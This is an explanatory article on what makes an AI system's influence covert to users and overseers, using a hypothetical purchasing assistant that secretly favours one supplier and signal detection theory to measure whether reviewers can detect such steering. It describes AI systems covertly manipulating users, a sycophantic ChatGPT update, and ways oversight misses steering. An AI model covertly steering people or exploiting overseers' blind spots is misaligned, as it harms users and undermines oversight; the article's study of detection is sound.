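# When does an AI system's influence count as covert to human overseers?

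## What does it mean for an AI system's influence to be covert, and covert to whom?

Covert influence by an AI system is influence that goes unnoticed by either the people whose choices it changes or the people whose job is to watch the system. The issue comes up mostly with large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they advise people in private on anything from a purchase to a vote. Researchers and companies want to know when such advice influences people without their knowledge, but they disagree on what "covert" means. The European Union already prohibits some forms of this influence.

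Some writers define covertness by what an operator discloses. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasive AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, calls a deployment covert when users get no reliable disclosure of automation or intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses on the goal, describing covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

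Influence can easily be covert in one of these senses and not the other. A chatbot's terms of service may state that it promotes a sponsor's goods, while its users, who never read the terms, don't know this. A bot may pose as a human salesman but push so hard that every customer recognizes the sales pressure. Disclosure is something the operator does, whereas awareness is a state of the person being influenced. Awareness comes in degrees, so one can at least try to measure it.

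Covert influence differs from manipulation, although the most influential definition of manipulation is "hidden influence". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, since it is manipulative but usually quite open. Carroll and colleagues also distinguish covertness from harm. Making organ donation the default raises registrations substantially, largely through inertia, and people dispute whether that harms anyone. Calling an influence covert therefore doesn't settle whether it is manipulative or bad.

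### Influence as a difference between groups

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) treats influence as an intervention meant to change a person's beliefs, values, goals or behaviour. This suits ethics, where a failed attempt may still be wrong, but it works less well for measurement. It counts attempts that change nothing and leaves out systems that shift people's choices without anyone intending it, the case that most concerns Carroll and colleagues. For measurement, it is better to define influence as a change in what people believe, choose or do, relative to comparable people whom the AI system did not steer.

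The comparison group is needed because a difference between people and their own earlier selves isn't enough to show manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good. For example, readers of a news feed end the week with different beliefs because of that week's events.

The choice of comparison group also matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Some participants discussed a question of policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal, while a control group flipped over static information cards that also favoured one option. The difference between the groups therefore measures what the conversation added to one-sided information. A control group with balanced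 cards, or with none, might well have produced a different figure.

Suppose a company's staff order supplies through an AI purchasing assistant that favours one supplier. Of the people who use it, 60% buy from that supplier, compared with 50% of similar people who use a neutral version, so the assistant's influence is ten percentage points. If the steering never drives anyone away from the supplier, then out of every hundred users, ten bought from it because of the steering and fifty would have bought from it anyway. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a far larger shift toward sponsored books, which few of the shoppers noticed.

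In this example the steering is present in all hundred conversations and changes the outcome of ten. For the other ninety users, the correct answer to "Was the assistant trying to sway you?" is yes, but the correct answer to "Did it sway you?" is no.

### What a person can be unaware of

Psychologists have made a similar distinction. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of evidence on how well people can report their own mental processes, concluded that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, sometimes unaware of their response, and sometimes unaware that the stimulus affected the response.

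Bermúdez and colleagues needed this kind of division because the draft EU law at the time prohibited certain "subliminal techniques" without defining them. Under the narrow one of their two definitions, a technique is subliminal if it is meant to influence a person's behaviour through a stimulus that the person does not notice. Their example is an experiment in which a car passed information about energy use to the driver through faint vibrations of the seat and seatbelt. Driving was more economical on the routes with vibrations, even for drivers who reported not noticing them.

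They reject the narrow definition on three grounds, one of them legal. The draft's preamble mentioned both stimuli beyond perception and "other subliminal techniques", so its drafters evidently meant to include more than imperceptible stimuli.

The scientific reason matters more for measurement. Unnoticed stimuli have weak effects, if any, which rarely last longer than a tenth of a second and seem to trigger an action only in people who already intend it. Whether a stimulus is subliminal also depends on the person and the situation. One person feels a vibration that another misses, and the same person may feel it in the morning but miss it when tired or distracted. An experimenter can therefore at best establish that a stimulus was subliminal for a certain person in a certain situation. Even then, much of the evidence is self-report, and people differ in how confident they want to be before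 they report perceiving something.

The ethical argument against the narrow definition is that it misses most of what worries people about AI. Uber told drivers who were about to stop work that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. In a 2014 study, researchers shifted voting preferences by more than 20% just by reordering the same thirty search results, and a large share of the participants did not realise it. Neither case involved anything too faint to perceive, since the drivers read the message and the participants read the results.

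The broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues propose covers techniques that aim to influence a person's behaviour while leaving them likely to remain unaware of at least one of these: the influence attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values and beliefs. For example, an advertisement would qualify if an algorithm had tailored its wording to the reader's personality without the reader knowing, even if the reader knew that it was an advertisement and that it had worked.

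One objection is that this definition covers nearly everything. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems never touch human decisions, that a "technique" must produce the unawareness predictably, and that the law prohibited only harmful distortions of behaviour. This does not fully answer the objection to the clause about how the influence works, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, even designers do not fully understand their black-box models. A buyer who sees that the purchasing assistant is pushing one supplier, but cannot explain how it chooses its words, would still count as unaware, and perhaps so would the engineer who built it.

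The other two clauses are easier to work with, but they need different tests. An experimenter can check directly whether users are unaware of the attempt, because the experimenter knows which users got the steering version. It is harder to establish that an individual user is unaware of the effect, since no buyer sees what they would have bought from the neutral assistant.

Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people about a system's influence can be unreliable, because subjects may be mistaken about what the system does, and a question about a particular influence can itself prompt them to answer yes. Bermúdez and colleagues give no figure for "likely to remain unaware", and they leave "subliminality measures" for each clause to future work.

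### The target and the overseer

Both definitions concern the target, the person whose beliefs or choices the AI system changes. The overseer, whose job is to monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong, matters just as much for safety.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, a user who happens to grow suspicious is not an overseer; an organisation has to appoint and train its overseers. One person may still have two of the roles of user, target and overseer. A radiologist who works with a diagnostic program and corrects its mistakes is both its user and its overseer.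 An employee told to check the purchasing assistant's advice before ordering is both its target and its overseer, and has to notice the assistant's influence while being subject to it.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, which the overseer can override before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers the system's behaviour across many tasks, often over days or weeks, and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

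Their example is a program that scores job applicants from recorded interviews. The program transcribes speech badly when the audio is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager can check the sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant in real time. A technician with a dashboard can see whether scores drift apart between groups of applicants. A compliance officer judges whether the drift the others report is unfair.

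A manager could handle every file carefully and never see that drift, because no single file contains it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The search can fail because a cue never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer overlooks or misreads it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, similarly require that an overseer have "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They also require that the overseer have the power to act.

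However, someone still has to interpret group figures. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system that selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. Their example has ten candidates of each sex, so the difference is one person. The women's rate is three quarters of the men's, which may cross a threshold the provider has set for unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor must still decide whether the result is unfair.

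Overseers sometimes notice problems that users miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that a user might come away with distorted beliefs, or hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to it. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got higher approval than average. This suggests that the users were unaware of the problem but does not prove it, since a person can enjoy flattery while recognising it as flattery. Transcripts also seldom show researchers what a user values or did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm.

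Overseers can also have plenty of data and still miss an AI system's influence because none of the data measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model behind ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the aggregate ratings from a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers who had talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and ratings, none of which measured sycophancy, and began to withdraw the update four days after starting its release.

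### Three observers of the purchasing assistant

The same holds for the assistant that moves purchases from 50% to 60%. What there is to notice depends on where the observer stands.

The user sees only one conversation, but knows better than anyone what they wanted to buy. They might notice that the assistant keeps returning to one supplier after they have named another. But they have no neutral assistant to compare it with, and if the supplier is decent, they have no reason to complain. Users also cannot tell by introspection whether the steering worked. Fifty of the sixty who bought from the favoured supplier would have done so anyway, and they would be right to say that the assistant did not change their choice.

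A reviewer who reads transcripts can see the wording and the purchase, but the purchase helps very little. Suppose half the transcripts come from each version, and the reviewer labels a conversation steered whenever the buyer chose the favoured supplier. That label is correct for 60% of the steered conversations and wrong for 50% of the neutral ones, so the reviewer is right 55% of the time overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. The wording may reveal more, for instance if the assistant mentions late deliveries only for rival firms, and a reviewer who has read many transcripts from both versions is more likely to notice this. But signs of an attempt to influence someone don't reliably show how much effect it had. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

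An auditor may be able to detect the assistant's influence without reading any conversations, by comparing purchase totals with those from a neutral version. If a thousand people used each version, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap less than once in 100,000 such comparisons. With a hundred users of each, it would do so in roughly one comparison in six, too often for the auditor to conclude much. The auditor needs the neutral version because a 60% share could simply mean that the supplier is cheap. Outsiders often have no such version to compare against, and Salvi and colleagues observe that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Even with a thousand users of each version, the auditor could not tell from the totals which buyers the assistant swayed, or how.

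This steering may be undetectable to the buyer but detectable to the auditor. A claim that it is "undetectable" is therefore incomplete without the observer, the evidence they had, and their task. A buyer who is asked afterwards "did anything seem odd?" has a different task from a reviewer who is given two transcripts and must pick the steered one. The claim also needs to include how often the observer misses steered conversations and how often they flag neutral ones, because a reviewer could avoid all misses by flagging every transcript, including the neutral ones.

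## How does signal detection theory separate the ability to detect from the readiness to report?

How often people flag steering depends both on how well they can tell steered conversations from others and on how readily they flag. Signal detection theory is a mathematical method for measuring the two separately. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for instance whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in research on memory, lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions.

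### Noisy evidence and a cut-off

Suppose a reviewer reads transcripts from two versions of the purchasing assistant, one that favours a particular supplier ("steered" transcripts) and one that is neutral ("clean" transcripts). Each transcript leaves an impression of how hard the assistant is pushing. Steered transcripts leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from the two groups overlap. The neutral assistant may praise the favoured supplier because it is the cheapest that day, and the steering version may have little chance to push because the buyer has already decided. The reviewer's attention also varies over the day.

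The theory treats this impression as a single quantity, the strength of the evidence. In the simplest version, this quantity is normally distributed within both the clean and the steered transcripts, with the same spread but a higher mean for the steered ones. The reviewer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every transcript whose evidence is stronger than that.

In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the cut-off, and anyone can see both. In most tasks the evidence is only in the observer's head, so an experimenter has to work out the cut-off from the observer's answers.

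Flagging a steered transcript is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a clean transcript is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. A reviewer who flags 20% of the steered transcripts misses the other 80%, so the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) are enough to describe the results. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time, the reviewer needs evidence that separates the two kinds of transcript better.

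### Calculating d′ and c

The two measures are sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

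To see why the formulas work, we can place the average clean transcript at 0 on the evidence scale and the average steered one at d′, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the cut-off is at k, the share of clean transcripts above it gives z(F) = −k, and the share of steered transcripts above it gives z(H) = d′ − k. In z(H) − z(F), k cancels, leaving d′, the distance between the two averages. Substituting both expressions into the formula for c gives k − d′/2, how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the averages.

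A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of transcript apart. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards letting transcripts pass, a negative c means they lean towards flagging them, and a c of zero means they lean neither way.

### Three reviewers

Three reviewers read the same large set of transcripts, half of them steered. The last column of the table gives the score the theory predicts for each reviewer if they instead see transcripts in pairs, one steered and one clean, and have to pick the steered one.

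| Reviewer | Steered flagged (H) | Clean flagged (F) | Steered missed | d′ | c | Predicted score on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 80% | 1.21 | 1.45 | 80% |
| B | 73% | 27% | 27% | 1.23 | 0 | 81% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.84 | 50% |

For reviewer A, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives a d′ of 1.21. Reviewer B's d′ is practically the same. B catches far more steering only because B flags on much weaker evidence, which also leads B to flag more than a quarter of the clean transcripts.

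A and C both miss 80% of the steered transcripts, but only C cannot tell them from clean ones. When A flags a transcript, it is ten times as likely to be steered as clean, whereas C's flags carry no information. A developer's statement that "reviewers missed 80% of the steered conversations" could describe either of them, so a miss rate alone cannot show that an influence is undetectable.

Simple corrections don't solve the problem. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 18 points for A and 46 for B, and the share of correct answers is 59% for A and 73% for B. Both measures make B look like a much better judge, although A and B differ almost entirely in how cautious they are.

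How often people report an influence depends on their cut-off as well as their ability to detect it, so the traditional threshold of noticing something half the time isn't a reliable test of whether an influence is detectable. *Is There a Threshold?*, a teaching page on the theory, shows this with two extremes. An observer with a d′ of 0 can still flag more than half of the signals by setting a low enough cut-off. Even at a d′ of 7, where the two distributions hardly overlap, a high enough cut-off can leave more than half of the signals unflagged.

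High hit rates can also mislead. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tests how well people and AI models can tell AI-made portraits from photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96.2% of the AI-made portraits, compared with 84.7% for the human participants. But it also called 68.2% of the real photographs AI-made, while the people did so for 14.3%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the people. The best models in the study surpassed young adults, with a d′ of up to 3.4. Among the human participants, d′ fell with age while c stayed near zero from the twenties to the sixties, so older participants were worse at telling the pictures apart but no more or less inclined to call one fake.

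The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A needs a reason to flag on weaker evidence, such as a new instruction or a smaller penalty for being wrong. The same instruction would only make C flag more transcripts of both kinds. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. Radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and this turned out to be partly because their criteria differed. They were then instructed to go through all the images with a low criterion first and re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

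### ROC curves, forced choice and small samples

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate describe a reviewer at a single cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. On the curve for a d′ of 1.21, a reviewer who accepts false alarms on 2% of clean transcripts catches 20% of the steered ones. At 10% false alarms the reviewer catches 47%, and at 50%, 89%. A and B are, in effect, at two points on this curve. C is on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

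Researchers can trace such a curve by asking for ratings instead of a yes or no. If reviewers rate each transcript from 1 (certainly clean) to 6 (certainly steered), the analyst can first count every rating above 1 as a flag, then every rating above 2, and so on up to 5. These five cutoffs give five points on the curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity and normally runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect performance.

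That area also equals the expected share of correct answers in a two-alternative forced-choice task, in which the reviewer sees one steered and one clean transcript and says which is which. Reviewers only have to compare the two, so the score doesn't depend on how much evidence they would want before accusing the assistant. They could still distort it by favouring whichever transcript comes first, so experimenters vary the order. Under the theory's assumptions the expected score is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For A this gives 80%, even though A misses four in five steered transcripts when seeing them one at a time, as in ordinary work. The forced-choice score measures how well A can tell the transcripts apart, but predicting what A will report also requires knowing A's criterion.

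Sensitivity is hard to estimate from small samples. If a reviewer reads ten steered and ten clean transcripts and flags four of the steered ones and none of the clean ones, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It notes that such extremes are common because a single test item contains few errors, and it recommends estimating sensitivity across several items.

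One of the usual corrections, the log-linear, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of transcripts of each kind. The reviewer's rates become 4.5/11 and 0.5/11, which gives a d′ of 1.46. Another common correction changes only the extreme rate, replacing 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of transcripts of that kind, and gives a d′ of 1.39 here. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two by simulation. Stanislaw and Todorov, citing that work, say the second may be less satisfactory, although it is more common. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every reviewer, including those with no extreme rates.

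Neither correction supplies the missing information. If the reviewer had flagged 40 of 100 steered transcripts and none of 100 clean ones, the observed rates would have been the same, but the log-linear correction would have given a d′ of 2.33. Ten clean transcripts are too few to distinguish a reviewer who would falsely flag one clean transcript in 20 from one who would falsely flag one in 200.

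### Applying the theory to human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on overseers reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They propose using signal detection theory to study what helps or hinders this. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the AI system and the person may affect either.

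Gaube and colleagues, who include Langer and Baum, give more concrete examples. Overseers may miss cues because of a poor interface, too little time, or inadequate attention, motivation or training. Cues can also be hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Most of these problems reduce sensitivity, because they leave the overseer with less evidence to tell good outputs from bad ones. Prior beliefs and the perceived costs of errors and interventions change how overseers interpret what they see, which affects the criterion more than sensitivity. Someone who expects the assistant to be honest, or who has to justify every flag to a manager, will want stronger evidence before flagging.

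Some influences plausibly affect both detection and readiness to report. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets give overseers a reason not to read carefully and a reason not to flag what they find, so only measuring d′ and c separately would show which had changed. The same applies when a language model is the overseer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's accuracy can change because it detects the difference better or because it flags more readily.

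An overseer is fairly simple to score when the errors are inaccuracies. If a program transcribes a word wrongly, someone can check what the applicant said against the recording. Unfairness is harder to score because, as Langer and colleagues stress, the researcher first has to choose a standard of fairness. In the earlier hiring example, the system selected women at three quarters of the men's rate. If the provider's standard is that no group's rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's, an overseer who flags this result scores a hit. If the employer examines the process and concludes that it was fair, the same flag is a false alarm. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that the overseer isn't bound by the provider's figure, and that EU non-discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition.

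The choice of fairness standard can change the measured sensitivity a great deal. Suppose an overseer flags 30 of 100 shortlists. One standard counts 40 of the 100 as unfair, including 24 of those flagged, which gives a hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 1.53. Another standard counts a partly different 40 as unfair, including only 15 of those flagged. The hit rate is now 37.5%, the false-alarm rate 25% and d′ only 0.36, although the overseer flagged the same shortlists. More data would not settle which figure is right. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

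### How the form of AI support moves the criterion

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the way an AI system presents its help changes people's sensitivity, their criterion or both. They recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 290. In each trial, participants saw sixteen words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. They completed ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without.

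Benk and Miller randomly assigned the participants to five groups. A control group had no AI assistance. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation. One got it alone, one got it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one got it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation. Benk and Miller call this design "hypothesis-driven". The assistance came from GPT-4 outputs prepared in advance, 70% of which were right.

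Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. The baseline c in the statistical model was 1.16, a strong tendency to answer that the theme was absent. It was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools, all statistically significant shifts. For a person with a d′ of 1, the largest shift, from 1.16 to 0.82, would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 9%.

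The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion 0.09 below the control group's, not a significant difference. The standard error was 0.06, so a true shift of 0.19, as large as the one from plain recommendations, is within the usual margin of error. This makes the result less clear than Benk and Miller's conclusion that this design keeps people's standards of evidence close to those of people without AI. This group also took the longest, 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 with plain recommendations.

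"Hidden bias" is a questionable name for the effect. The criterion remained positive in every group, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral, and the shift counts as a bias only if the unaided criterion was the right one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a mathematical model of people working with an automated detector, gives a reason to doubt that it was. When the detector is informative, people do best with two criteria, a lower one when the system raises an alert and a higher one when it doesn't. A single c for each person averages over both situations, so it cannot show whether Benk and Miller's participants were using the advice sensibly or just following it.

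The study is also limited as evidence about oversight because its signal was a theme in a word puzzle, not an error or a steering attempt by the AI. A lower criterion therefore meant accepting themes more readily, not catching the AI out more often. With ten trials per phase, each person's rates also rest on only a few answers, so a small difference in d′ is easy to miss. Benk and Miller write that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but they tested lay people, and their evidence is that task knowledge predicted sensitivity and had no effect on the criterion. The experiment does establish that interface design can change how much evidence people require without any visible change in their accuracy. A company that redesigned its review screen and then saw more flags could not assume that its reviewers had become better at spotting steering.

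### What the calculation assumes

The formula for d′ assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly doubtful, and it could easily fail for AI influence. Steering ranges from blatant to barely visible, so steered transcripts may vary more than clean ones.

Suppose the evidence from clean transcripts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from steered transcripts has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With a high cut-off, a reviewer might flag 30% of the steered transcripts and 2.3% of the clean ones, which the formula converts to a d′ of about 1.5. With a lower cut-off, the same reviewer might flag 68% and 31%, for a d′ of about 1.0. The reviewer's ability is the same in both cases, but d′ has changed with the criterion, although it is supposed to be independent of it.

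An analyst can detect the problem from ratings but not from yes-or-no answers, which give only one pair of rates per reviewer. If the analyst plots z(H) against z(F) for each rating cut-off, the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the clean transcripts divided by that of the steered ones. Equal standard deviations give a slope of 1. In this example the slope is two thirds, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.75 wherever the reviewer puts the cut-off.

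This affects the comparison of the three reviewers. If steered transcripts varied that much more, A's rates would imply a distance of 0.79 between the two averages and B's a distance of 1.53, so B would be the better judge. Even the conclusion that C cannot detect the steering depends on the assumption. If the steered transcripts were half as variable as the clean ones, C could flag 20% of each and still pick the steered transcript from a pair about 65% of the time. C should therefore take a forced-choice test or give ratings before anyone draws that conclusion.

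The calculation also requires knowing which cases contain the signal. An experimenter who runs both versions of the purchasing assistant knows this for every transcript. A company that monitors a live system doesn't, so it has to mix in transcripts it knows to be steered or clean. Mislabeled transcripts distort the result. For example, if some supposedly clean transcripts contain steering, each one that a reviewer correctly flags counts as a false alarm. Even the experimenter doesn't know which buyers the assistant swayed, so one can measure d′ for noticing the attempt to steer, but not for noticing its effect on a particular buyer.

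Finally, d′ describes an observer's performance on a particular set of cases. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of transcripts in which the assistant steers by falsely claiming that rival firms deliver late. The reviewer flags 10% of those in which it steers by listing the favoured supplier first, and also 10% of clean transcripts. The d′ is 2.56 for the false claims and 0 for the ordering. Pooling the two methods gives a d′ of 1.28 if the test set has equal numbers of each, and 2.20 if nine in ten steered transcripts contain the false claims. The company could not tell from either pooled figure that its reviewer cannot detect steering by ordering.

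d′ depends just as much on the clean cases. If the neutral assistant often recommends the favoured supplier for good reasons, its transcripts will look more like steering and d′ will fall. A developer who changes the model, or finds that it has begun to influence people in a new way, therefore has to measure d′ again. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that empirical tests of overseers take considerable resources and expertise, that their results may not transfer to other contexts, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them, for example after each system update or change of staff.

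## Should "undetected" mean that people cannot tell, or that they say they noticed nothing?

Reviewer A passes 80% of the steered transcripts, yet can pick the steered transcript from a pair 80% of the time. Whether A is unaware of the steering in the transcripts that pass depends on what "unaware" means. Psychologists have disagreed about how to define it since the nineteenth century, mostly when studying much simpler influences, such as faint pressures on the skin and words shown too briefly to read.

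Some psychologists count people as unaware of an influence only at or below the objective threshold, the level at which they do no better than chance when forced to guess whether it was present. Others use the subjective threshold, the level at or below which people say they noticed nothing. They disagree about the range between the two thresholds, where people say they noticed nothing but still guess better than chance.

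*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes an 1884 experiment in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow felt a gentle pressure on a finger, followed by a slightly stronger or weaker one. They rated their sense of the difference from 0 to 3 and said which pressure was stronger. Even when they gave a rating of 0, they were right well over half the time.

### Eriksen's case for the objective threshold

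In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen reviewed decades of such findings and rejected the usual interpretation. *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness* (Blake, 2020) reports that Eriksen saw no convincing evidence that people respond to stimuli too weak for them to tell apart in words. He distrusted people's descriptions of their own experience and thought rating scales were hard to standardise across people and experiments.

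One of the studies he examined, by Norman Dixon, shows what worried him. Dixon presented twelve words, some neutral and some emotional, too dimly and briefly for anyone to identify. After each one, participants said the first word that came to mind, and they never guessed right. A week later they got a list of the twelve words, heard their guesses read out, and matched each guess to the word on the list that seemed most associated with it. They matched a guess to the word they had been shown when they made it more often than they would have by chance, so Dixon concluded that they had perceived the words unconsciously.

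Eriksen and a colleague repeated the experiment and got the same result. Participants who could not name any of the words had still picked up something about them. But the control conditions the researchers added, such as upside-down words, indicated that participants had probably relied on the look of the words, for instance the number of letters, and not on their meaning.

Eriksen therefore preferred to judge awareness by whether people can tell stimuli apart. John Kihlstrom, whom Blake quotes, objected that this standard rules out perception without awareness by definition, because the evidence for such perception was correct guessing, which the standard counts as awareness.

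The objection holds for guessing, but an influence can show up in other ways. After Eriksen, researchers began to pair a direct measure, which tests whether people can detect or report a stimulus, with an indirect measure, which tests whether the stimulus changed their behaviour. In a typical experiment, a hidden word appears just before a visible one, and the researcher checks whether the hidden word speeds up or slows down the response to the visible one. If people do no better than chance on the direct measure but the indirect measure still shows an effect, the influence is undetected even by Eriksen's standard.

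Eriksen also conceded that people often use visible cues without knowing it, as when they judge depth or the size of a distant object. This matters for AI systems because a buyer can likewise read every word the purchasing assistant writes without realising that the words favour one supplier.

### Cheesman and Merikle's case for the subjective threshold

Cheesman and Merikle became the main defenders of the subjective threshold, although their first results supported Eriksen. In experiments published in 1984, they flashed a colour word such as "red", obscured it with a masking pattern, and had participants respond to a patch of colour. People are normally slower when the word and the colour conflict. The conflict had no effect when exposures were so short that participants did no better than chance at choosing between the possible words. With longer exposures, the effect grew along with participants'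 ability to identify the words.

These results contradicted Anthony Marcel's earlier reports of effects from words that participants supposedly could not detect. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues point out in *New methods, old questions* (2025) that Marcel treated anyone scoring below 60% as unaware, although guessing gives 50%.

But Cheesman and Merikle also asked participants how well they thought they were doing. Participants believed they were guessing even at exposures considerably longer than those at which they really were. At these longer exposures the hidden words did affect them. Cheesman and Merikle argued that the boundary that matters is the exposure below which people believe they are guessing, because that is where their own experience changes.

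In 1986 they showed that the boundary was more than a difference in what people say. They used only two colours and made most trials conflicting, so the word "red" usually meant that the patch would be the other colour. Participants who could read the words used this pattern and responded faster on conflicting trials than on matching ones. When the words fell below the subjective threshold, participants were slower on conflicting trials, as usual, which showed that the words still affected them but that they could not use the words to plan ahead.

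### The criterion problem

A person who says "I saw nothing" may not have experienced the stimulus at all, or may have experienced it faintly and decided that it didn't count. Michel, in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, calls the difficulty of telling these apart the criterion problem. It arises whenever someone has to turn a vague impression into a yes or a no.

Michel gives two reasons to expect people to be too cautious about weak stimuli in particular. People seem to use a single cut-off for stimuli of varying strength, so a cut-off that suits the average stimulus is too high for the faintest. They also tend to keep false alarms below some tolerable level. An observer who allows false alarms on 5% of blank trials will report 91% of stimuli if d′ is 3 but only 26% if d′ is 1, and c rises from about 0.1 to about 1.1.

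*Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an experimenter can shift such reports. Participants watched a rapid stream of textures made of short lines and pressed a button whenever they saw a square whose lines ran at right angles to the background. They heard an unpleasant tone and paid a small fine for every miss in half of the ten-minute blocks, and for every false alarm in the other half.

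Sensitivity barely changed (d′ was 2.12 when misses were costly and 2.39 when false alarms were), but the criterion rose from −0.30 to 0.73. By the standard formulas, these averages correspond to missing about 9% of the squares in the first condition and about 32% in the second. A small fine therefore more than tripled the share of squares that went unreported, while participants' ability to tell squares from plain textures, if anything, improved slightly.

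A second group did the same task with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four points running from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Researchers who use it hope that people will choose the lowest rating only when they saw nothing. Fahrenfort and colleagues told this group to report their experience regardless of the feedback, and to press 0 only if they were completely convinced that there was no square. The fines still shifted their answers, so asking a more careful question is not enough to stop people's criterion from affecting what they report.

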